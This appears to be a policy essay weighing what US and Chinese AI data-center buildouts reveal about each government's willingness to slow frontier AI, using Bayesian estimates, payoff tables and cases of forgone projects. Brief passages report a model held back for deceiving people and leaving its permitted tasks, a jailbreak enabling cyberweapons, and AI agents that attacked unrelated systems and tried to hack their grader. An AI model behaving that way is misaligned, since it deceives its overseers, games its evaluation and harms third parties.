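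A secret complex would be much stronger evidence that a government is unwilling to hold back. It would have no paying customers, so commerce couldn't explain it, and a government that hoped for a mutual limit would normally want its rival to be able to check what it had. The chance that a willing government would build one is still 0.20, since it might hide a site to protect it from theft or as insurance against a rival that cheats.

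Failing to find a secret complex is evidence that a government is willing to hold back, but its strength depends on how likely the observer was to find one if it existed. An observer with no means of detection learns nothing from finding none. If the observer had an even chance of spotting a complex, the probability of seeing nothing is 0.90 for a willing government and 0.70 for an unwilling one. Seeing nothing then raises the probability that the government is willing from 0.30 to only 0.36.

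The 0.85 is the figure most open to dispute. Someone who thinks a willing government would have built the same only half the time would end at 0.18 instead of 0.27. The prior matters even more. An observer who starts at 0.10 ends at 0.09, and one who starts at 0.50 ends at 0.46, so two people who disagree about whether Trump or Xi is willing to hold back will disagree almost as much after taking the data centers into account.

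### Holding back alone and holding back together

The hypothesis above describes a government that would hold back if its rival did too. Governments that would hold back whatever their rivals did are rarer, and a buildout is strong evidence that a government isn't one of them. If such a government had only a 0.20 chance of building, an observer who initially put the probability of facing one at 0.05 should lower it to about 0.01 after seeing the buildout.

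It is nearly certain that neither government is holding back alone, but it doesn't follow that they wouldn't hold back together. A government that fears being the only one to stop has good reason to keep building until the other agrees to stop too.

An organisation can call for slower frontier AI development while buying more computing, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in 2026. In April it arranged for up to 5 GW of new capacity from Amazon, and in May it took over all the computing at SpaceX's Colossus One data center. In September its chief executive called for a slower pace at the frontier. *美国AI减速论暗战背后* (Li Yuhua, 2026), a Chinese essay that is very suspicious of American motives, argues that these actions are consistent. It says Anthropic needs demand for AI to hold up but would gain from a slower race to train the next model, because it could sell its current models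 for longer and use more of its chips to serve customers.

Whether or not Li Yuhua is right about the motive, the example supports a high probability that a government willing to hold back would still have built the same. But it is only one case, and a company answers to investors in a way that a government does not.

### The case that neither government will leave the race

On the bleakest reading, the buildouts show that the American and Chinese governments would turn down even a fair mutual deal. García Herrero (2026) came close to this view after the September summit, writing in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that neither Washington nor Beijing "intends to slow down". She also listed pressures on the American side, including tighter financing and a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centers. A government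 that carries on despite such pressures presumably cares a lot about the result. Before the summit, a former Trump administration official went further, telling Politico that "there isn't a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard (2026), *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*).

Officials still in office used similar language. As early as June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September, at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, he claimed "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

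House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN on 13 September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). He rejected a moratorium again on 15 September, telling reporters that losing the American edge would have serious national security implications for every family (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

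The timing of Johnson's refusals makes them more than routine. On 12 September, the day before the first of them, the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, then jointly asked the government for the same thing. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, called their pairing perhaps the strangest sight of the week. With Xi about to arrive in Washington, an administration waiting for a chance to propose a mutual slowdown would rarely find a better one, but Trump passed it up. China's foreign ministry also dismissed the idea that week.

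Passing up that opening is better evidence for the race than any buildout. Suppose a government willing to hold back would have passed it up 60% of the time, perhaps to avoid looking eager, and an unwilling one 95% of the time. Then the probability that the government is willing falls from 0.30 to 0.21, three times the drop from the buildout.

Even so, the officials' reasons don't cover the case where China stops too. Johnson opposed a moratorium because China would overtake the United States, a reason that would no longer apply. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, but he also expected Trump and Xi to "keep tabs and make commitments to one another". Bessent's warning is likewise about China pulling ahead.

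The administration's treatment of its own companies also fits badly with the idea that losing to China would be ruinous. Johnson said of the AI firms, "If they want to slow it down, they should". Bessent said that they could stop at any time (KTRH, 2026, *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"*). He also refused to shield them from liability, telling them that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A government convinced that nothing else would matter if China won would be unlikely to let five or six chief executives decide whether to keep going. Either the officials don't entirely believe their own warnings, or they are confident that no company will stop.

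The same remarks can also be read less comfortingly. An official who thinks falling behind would be the end of everything might accept a mutual halt in principle, but would need near certainty that China had stopped. Given today's verification methods, demanding that much certainty would be hard to distinguish from refusing to halt.

### The case for commerce and industrial policy

A second group of writers doubts that the buildouts are mainly about beating a rival. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is. They compare the alarm over a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 with the reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks the two countries are running different races, and suggests that Xi might answer an American request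 to slow down by telling the Americans to deal with their own runaway AI.

Li Yuhua gives the most detailed account of how commerce could drive the American buildout without a government push. OpenAI's expected growth helps data-center developers borrow, lets Oracle keep building despite negative free cash flow, and encourages chipmakers to invest. Nvidia went as far as guaranteeing part of the financing for OpenAI's Ohio campus. Each firm's plans depend on the others continuing, so none dares to stop first.

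Li Yuhua calls the AI laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would do better if everyone slowed. A laboratory that releases its next model without delay avoids losing customers to rivals that also keep going, and takes customers from any that delay. All of them might still welcome a joint delay, which would give them longer to earn money from existing models before paying for the next round.

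The evidence for this reading is at least as good for China. Chinese planners present their computing networks as a way to support growth and spread AI through industry, and local officials earn promotion by attracting investment. The draft rule on domestic chips would guarantee Huawei a market but somewhat hinder frontier training.

If commerce explains the buildouts, their likelihood ratio is very close to 1, because a government willing to hold back and one unwilling to do so would both have customers, ambitious mayors and chipmakers to support.

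But commerce can't explain everything the two governments have done. Export controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and no business reason required Trump to open the Genesis order by describing a race for technology dominance. A data center can also be used later for purposes other than the one it was built for.

Commercial interests can also make a government less willing to hold back over time. Li Yuhua notes that shares in chip and AI infrastructure companies fell as soon as the September talk of slowing began. A president who had no strong view on racing in 2024 could find in 2027 that holding back would hurt pension funds, lenders and several of the country's largest companies. The buildout would then have changed the government's intentions, even though it was poor evidence of them at first.

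### The case for a hedge or a bargaining position

The third reading is that the governments are building because they have no deal, and that the capacity would give them something to trade if talks became serious. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that Beijing's refusal to slow down probably reflects its current relations with Washington rather than a permanent stance. He expects Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies find more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

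Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to win a mutual one. Under that strategy, an American lead is worth having partly because the United States could give some of it up.

Some of the autumn's diplomacy fits this reading. Trump told CBS in November that he didn't "mind guardrails" but did not want rules that left the country in "a deep second position", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He was objecting to slowing down while other countries do not. A few days later, Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit to slowing development, according to The Straits Times' *US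 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Outside observers mostly expect limited cooperation. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping slowdown unlikely but sees a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers shouldn't count them out either. However, cooperation on particular dangers may well mean restraint in how AI is used, which would leave the buildouts untouched.

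The hedge reading has less direct evidence than the other two. Singer makes a forecast about China and Salib advises the United States, but neither shows that either government chose its data centers with a future deal in mind. The reading is also hard to disprove, because almost any amount of building could be a hedge. Evidence supports it only where it predicts something the other two don't, such as a government that builds more slowly once its rival does.

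### The security dilemma between Washington and Beijing

Two governments can end up in a race that neither wants, a problem the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. One state arms to make itself safer, its neighbour can't be sure the arms are defensive and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis later argued that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. Data centres meet the second condition almost perfectly, since the same building can run a hospital's software or train a system for cyberattacks.

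A small example with invented payoffs shows how two governments that are both willing to hold back can still both build. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This government builds | 3 | 2 |

This government is willing in the sense used above, because it prefers to hold back when its rival does, by 4 to 3. But it must choose without knowing what the rival will do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only when *p* is more than two-thirds.

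At a *p* of 0.30, building is worth 2.3 and holding back 1.2, so the government builds. If its rival has the same payoffs and the same doubts, it builds too, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4 by holding back. Each then takes the other's buildout as slight confirmation of its fears. An unwilling government's payoff table differs in one cell. It values building while its rival holds back at more than 4, say 5, so it would build however much it trusted the other side.

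Making it less dangerous to hold back alone also helps. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Early warning that a rival was cheating would reduce the danger, because the government holding back could resume building before it fell far behind. Singer considers such verification essential but describes the science as being at an early stage.

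In practice, the two governments have had little chance to learn about each other. They held no official AI talks between 2024 and September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). American officials had wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit, and a working group that included technical experts with authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI was combined with trade and other issues in a single meeting.

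Each side attributes hostile motives to the other. Johnson and Bessent assume that China would use an American pause to get ahead, while many Chinese commentators assume that Americans propose a pause to stop China from catching up. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, collected several of these commentators' views for Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's press group. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, argued that a leader whose advantage is shrinking will naturally want its competitors to slow down, and predicted that no American company would actually slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the slowdown talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

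These suspicions have some basis. The most prominent American proposal came with a request for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see a plan in which the United States chooses to slow down while China is forced to. Li Yuhua compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's side planned to kill a guest. If a deal relied on testing models and monitoring computing power, American industry standards could become the international rules and limit China's ability to catch up. If China refused, Americans could accuse it of rejecting responsibility for AI safety.

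Beijing's official answer was more guarded. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance. He called for open development for everyone's benefit but did not offer to slow down. In November Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, argued for cooperation on governing AI, but he did not mention a slower pace in the remarks ChinaTechNews quoted.

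The experts in Qi's article are wrong to treat both the call to slow down and the refusal to slow down as signs of containment, because under Bayes' rule an observation and its opposite can't both raise the probability of the same hypothesis. If an America trying to contain China is more likely than a sincere one to ask for a pause, it must be less likely to refuse one. The experts could reply that companies made the call and officials made the refusal, so both can happen at once. But that mixture is no evidence about which kind of government China faces if both kinds would have produced it.

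American officials make a similar mistake when they take every Chinese data center as proof of a race. Zhou Mi, another expert in the article, described the problem fairly when he said that the United States assumes others "will do to them what they would do to others", but several of his colleagues make the same assumption.

### Five observations that separate the readings

All three readings predict large buildouts, but of different kinds. The table lists what each one predicts.

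| What to look at | If it is a race | If it is commerce and industrial policy | If it is a hedge or bargaining position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training the strongest models has first call on chips | Most chips serve customers and industry | Capacity can switch between uses |
| Timing | Building speeds up after a rival's advance | Building follows demand and finance | Building slows if the rival slows |
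| Secrecy | The state hides its most important sites | Owners advertise for customers | The rival can see enough to bargain over |
| Reversibility | Stopping is slow and costly for the state | Owners stop when profits fall | The government keeps a practical way to stop |
| Who decided | National leaders choose and pay | Companies and local officials choose | Leaders link building decisions to talks |

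The evidence mostly suggests a commercial purpose, since frontier training probably takes up a minority of AI computing in both countries. But that minority could matter a great deal, because a government could race to build frontier AI with a tenth of its country's chips and leave the rest to shops and hospitals.

Timing is unusually good evidence of why a project was built because it is hard to fake afterwards. Liu and Widder recount that Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment" within days of DeepSeek's release in January 2025. The Chinese model changed how American politicians talked, but it can't have caused the project at Abilene, where builders had been clearing land since the previous May. China likewise launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing" in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The draft rule that Chinese suppliers should provide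 most of the technology looks more like a response to Washington, specifically to American export controls. It would make China harder to cut off from foreign technology rather than speed up its frontier AI development.

Neither side has slowed first so far, so nobody has seen how the other would respond. Seeing that response would do the most to distinguish a race from a hedge.

The largest known sites in both countries are visible from space. Stargate's developers also file permits and give tours, as a company with lenders and neighbours would. China publishes much less about its clusters, but its authorities also publish little about many ordinary things, so secrecy there is weaker evidence against restraint than it would be in the United States. A hidden site would be stronger evidence if its owner had gone to unusual trouble to conceal its power supply or cooling.

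A data center is easy to switch off and almost as easy to switch back on. A buildout is therefore compatible with later restraint, as the hedge reading requires, but a rival has little reason to trust a pause. Whether the government could order a pause matters more. The Chinese government controls the telecom companies that own a third of the country's capacity, and its planners already restrict where others may build. The U.S. government has less direct control over Stargate, and its officials have been telling the companies that they can decide for themselves whether to slow down.

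The United States and China differ most in who decided to build. Private companies made most of the American decisions, so the American buildout tells us little about what Trump would accept from Xi. The Chinese buildout is better evidence of what the government wants, but it seems to want mostly growth and independence from foreign chips.

These observations suggest that commerce and industrial policy explain most of what the two countries have built. The race reading better explains the officials' words, the Genesis order and the export controls. The hedge reading is still possible, mainly because neither government has yet faced a rival that slowed down.

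### Counting related programmes as one observation

Many programmes together may seem to be strong evidence even if a single buildout is weak evidence. For example, an observer could list ten American programmes: the seven original Stargate sites, OpenAI's newer campuses in Georgia and Ohio, and the Genesis Mission. Applying the likelihood ratio of 0.87 once for each programme lowers the probability that the government is willing to hold back from 0.30 to 0.09.

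This calculation is wrong because it treats the ten programmes as independent. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if, for a given kind of government, learning of one programme does not make the next more likely. The Stargate sites clearly do not meet this condition. They share a customer, several backers and a demand forecast, so learning that Abilene went ahead makes Shackelford County much more likely under either hypothesis.

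The weight of each further programme as evidence depends on how likely it was, given the ones already counted. Suppose each programme after the first had a 0.97 chance under a government willing to hold back and a 0.99 chance under an unwilling one. All ten together would lower the probability that the government is willing from 0.30 to about 0.24. The full list is still stronger evidence than one site, but most of its apparent strength is gone.

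China's three announced investment totals overlap, so an observer who treats each one as new evidence makes the same error, counting much the same decision three times.

Repeated statements also add little new evidence. Bessent expressed the same view in June and September, and Johnson gave the same reason on 13 September and again two days later. News sites then repeated each remark many times. If Johnson's first refusal lowered an observer's estimate, the second should hardly have changed it.

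## Searching for a frontier project that either government gave up

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that either the American or the Chinese government has given up a frontier project. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six American companies had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those steps may make frontier AI safer, but they don't require any company to give up a model or a data center.

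The table lists the cases that come closest, along with a British one for comparison.

| What somebody gave up or held back | Who decided | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal programme to reach AGI, proposed in 2024 | Nobody; Congress did not take it up | None stated | Private companies pursued the same goal |
| Nvidia chips that China could have bought | Beijing | To build up Chinese chipmakers | China used domestic and rented chips |
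| Chip access for Chinese companies, November 2026 | Washington | To keep computing power from China | The US kept all its own computing power |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, June 2026 | Washington | Fear of cyberattacks | Washington lifted the order after 18 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra model | OpenAI | Poor results in safety tests | OpenAI released a successor in November |
| General access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability | Anthropic released a similar model in June |
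| A supercomputer in Edinburgh, 2024 | The British government | To save money | The government revived it ten months later |

### The AGI programme that Congress never funded

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. It called for multiyear government contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies and for the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, but it did not name a sum.

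Nobody with authority over the programme seems to have turned it down, though it looks like a good candidate because it would have been the government's own frontier project and it doesn't exist. The commission could only recommend the programme, so it never reached the announced stage. Congress passed no law to create it, and there is no sign that legislators voted on it or that caution played a part.

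In the same year, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed a bill to give the Energy Department about $12 billion over five years for AI. It ended similarly, expiring with that Congress in January 2025, as most bills do.

Companies then used their own money to do much of what the commission had wanted, so the government gave up little by not funding a programme itself.

### Chips that Beijing didn't buy and Washington wouldn't sell

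The largest candidate by far is the computing power Beijing has passed up in Nvidia's H200 chips. The think tank IFP estimated that the US rule of January 2026 could let China buy up to a million of them, but China has ordered few. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so a million would have added more than half to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted in China in April. Washington might not have licensed that many, but even a fraction would have helped Chinese developers.

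Refusing those chips may well have slowed Chinese frontier AI. But a government that wanted to slow it would also have limited other sources of computing power. Beijing is instead paying to expand domestic chip production, and Chinese companies still rent chips abroad. Bessent's explanation, that China is protecting its own chip industry, fits these facts better than caution does.

The American rule of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers may reduce sales for Nvidia and the owners of those data centers, but it takes no chips away from the United States. The country might even gain some, since buyers elsewhere can take what Chinese customers can't. The rule therefore gives Beijing no reason to think Washington would accept limits on itself.

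### Models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

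In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Both companies probably lost revenue, so these decisions are better evidence of caution than a statement would have been. But each had already trained the model it held back. Anthropic restrained only its model's use, and OpenAI gave up at most a few weeks of sales before GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Nothing indicates that the US government asked for either decision, so Beijing can learn little about Washington from them.

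### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government came closest to holding back frontier AI on 12 June, three days after the Fable 5 release. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

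The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

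Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and contrasts it with the administration's usual hands-off policy on exporting AI models. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's (2026) *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

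For 18 days, the US government kept two of the world's strongest models from their users and accepted some risk to confidence in the American AI industry. This is stronger evidence of restraint than any other candidate provides, but the order covered access to finished models, so it shows restraint in use rather than development. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

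At first the US government reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it later restricted OpenAI's models too, which makes a pure vendetta less likely. A rival could reasonably conclude that Washington will interrupt a product over a security fear, but would have much less reason to expect it to accept slower development.

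### Britain's cancelled supercomputer

A real cancellation can be misleading, as one in Britain was. In August 2024 the new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects that the previous government had announced. About £800 million of that was for an exascale computer at the University of Edinburgh, which would have done a billion billion high-precision calculations a second. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for it.

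Ministers said their predecessors had promised the money without budgeting for it. In January 2025 the same government adopted a plan to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The computer would probably have opened well behind the largest commercial AI clusters, so it wasn't quite a frontier project either.

When a government cancelled a large, partly built computing project in August 2024, the reason ministers gave suggested that they wanted to save money, and their actions over the next ten months confirmed it. An observer at the time might have mistaken the decision for caution about AI.

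### Whether Washington can stop a training run

A government can't take credit for allowing or forgoing something it has no power over. No American statute plainly lets the president halt a company's training run. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. Existing laws could support parts of such a system, and the two most promising are export controls and the Defense Production Act.

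Export controls cover technology that leaves the country or reaches a foreign national inside it. The Commerce Department can impose them on a single company by private letter without consulting the public, as it did in June. The controls are hard to apply to the use of an AI model because the user only sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the company's servers.

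Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the June order's legal basis novel and uncertain because Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules and said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Commerce could respond that rivals can copy many of a model's abilities by training their own models on its outputs. But Commerce's rules exempt ordinary compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

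Export controls fit training less well. An American company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. The Commerce Department could keep foreign researchers off the project by restricting access to the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest use of its authority. That might slow a laboratory badly, but it would not prohibit the training run.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, but not to make them ask permission. His order has since been rescinded. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that Congress designed the act's main powers for steel mills and tank factories. A president might try to use the act to fill a data center with government work, leaving no room for a training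 run, but nobody has tested that idea. When Lawfare wrote, Congress had extended the act only through September 2026.

Emergency economic powers look even weaker. Lawfare dismissed them fairly quickly as a basis for making companies submit models for vetting, and Harvard Law Review notes that they don't cover "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

In practice, the government may not need a strong case to stop a company for a few weeks. In June, Anthropic complied the same day, well before any court could rule. A lasting halt to training would be much harder without Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a new law must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

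These limits only partly excuse the administration. It can't easily forbid private training today, but it hasn't asked Congress for the power to do so. In September it chose a voluntary accord with AI companies instead, and Trump backed faster data-center construction the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

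### Whether Beijing can

China's main rules on generative AI, from 2023, also deal with release rather than training. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer certain services to the public, while internal research is exempt. But Beijing depends less on specific statutes. It controls the state telecom companies and the large banks, its planners decide where companies may build large data centers, and officials can simply tell a company to stop.

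Beijing has already shut down one computing industry. In 2021 it banned Bitcoin mining, in which miners use warehouses of specialised computers to compete for digital currency. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half that spring to about zero in July. By early 2022 the share was back to about a fifth, because some miners had resumed in secret.

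The ban suggests that Beijing could stop a training run at a known site within weeks, though it might struggle to find smaller or disguised ones. It would also have trouble stopping runs on rented chips in other countries. Beijing has more power than Washington to stop frontier training, so its failure to do so is slightly better evidence of what it wants.

### The requests to slow down that both governments declined

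In 2026 the American government had several chances to start holding back at the industry's own request. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. By mid-September the letter had almost 1,400 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

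Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems may soon do most AI research themselves, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that there is not yet a way for them to do it together.

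The letter asked for the option to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. Mowshowitz agrees with critics that any tool for pacing AI would give some group power over its direction, but he thinks this is a reason to design the tool well.

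Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

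Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

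The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already dissented.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would let the government block risky training, whereas in June he had asked only for the power to block or deter deployment. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this rule to itself.

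If a company normally took six months between model generations, a wait of two to three months would lengthen the cycle by a third to a half, unless other work filled the time. A government that imposed such a wait would be showing restraint but not giving up a project. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable".

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called it regulatory capture, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge has some merit, since audits and evaluators cost small developers proportionally more than large ones. But the waiting period would fall mainly on the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

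The title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, states the most common objection. This objection is strongest against a slowdown by democratic countries alone, the only kind possible while Beijing refuses to join. Amodei would, however, keep the export controls on chips. How much a few months' delay would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead, and its sevenfold advantage in computing power suggests that it could withstand some delay.

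The practical objections may be harder to answer. Leicht and Singer point out that the companies have not agreed on what to limit, which could be a model's abilities, the computing power behind it or the share of resources that goes to new systems. If one major developer refused to take part, the world could face almost as much risk as before. Some people also argue that Trump could use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to stop the companies from coordinating.

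Johnson and Bessent both said in September that AI companies were free to slow down. The administration could easily show its willingness to accept a slowdown by promising not to prosecute companies for slowing down together, but there is no sign that it has done so.

### How much the silence proves

An empty list of forgone projects could mean that neither government has ever given one up, or that outsiders never learned of the ones they did. Officials who decide against a project early leave little evidence of it. An adviser may propose a federal training complex and a budget office may strike it from a draft without the public ever hearing of it. China publishes so little about its planning that even a fairly advanced project could disappear unnoticed.

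The calculation used for the buildouts also shows that public silence about abandoned frontier projects should change an observer's mind very little. Suppose a government is willing to hold back if its rival does. Since the rival hasn't, assume there is only a 10% chance that this government has already given up a frontier project, and a 50% chance that the public would know if it had. The probability of silence is then 95%. For an unwilling government, which might still drop a project to save money, assume it is 99.5%. Silence then lowers the probability that the government is willing from 0.30 to 0.29.

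Finding no report of an abandoned project is stronger evidence against the view that a government would hold back alone than against the view that it would hold back if its rival did. If a government willing to hold back alone had an 80% chance of having given something up by now, the probability of finding no report would be 60%, and an initial probability of 0.05 that a government is willing to hold back alone would fall to 0.03. All these inputs are guesses. The result depends mostly on how likely a government was to have acted already, and a government waiting for its rival had little reason to act.

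A government that appears to have no frontier project may be running one in secret. Money limits how large a hidden American site could be. The US intelligence budget was about $106 billion in 2024, and a data center like Abilene, at $31 billion, would take almost 30% of that. But a secret project could rent part of a commercial data center instead of building its own site, and from outside, a classified training run there would look like any other work.

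The silence is much stronger evidence that neither government has sent a signal. A government that gives up a project to reassure its rival wants the rival to know. It could use private channels, so the public might not hear at first, but American and Chinese officials have described each other's intentions all year without mentioning any such gesture. This suggests that neither knows of a frontier project the other quietly dropped out of caution.

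## Learning from weapons programmes that states cancelled

Neither government is known to have given up a frontier AI project, so nobody can yet study how its rival would respond. But states have given up weapons, and historians often know how rival states interpreted the decision.

In two of five well-documented cases where a state cancelled a weapons programme, its rival made matching cuts. These were the scrapping of battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. In the other three, the rival kept building or testing. Every government had motives besides restraint, including in the two cases with matching cuts, and the rivals that made those cuts did so mostly for their own reasons.

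| What a state gave up | Stage it had reached | Other motives | Could the rival check? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capital ships, 1922 | 15 old ships in service, 13 under construction | Saving money | Yes | Scrapped ships of its own |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | A working programme with stockpiles | Little military use for them | Only at known sites | Signed a ban and secretly expanded |
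| US B-1 bomber, 1977 | Prototypes flying, production close | High cost and a cheaper replacement | Yes | Made no comparable cut |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 to 1987 | A running test programme | Turning Western opinion against Reagan | For most tests | Kept testing |
| US short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Deployed weapons | Fear of losing track of Soviet weapons | Partly | Announced similar cuts within eight days |

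### Osgood's arms race in reverse

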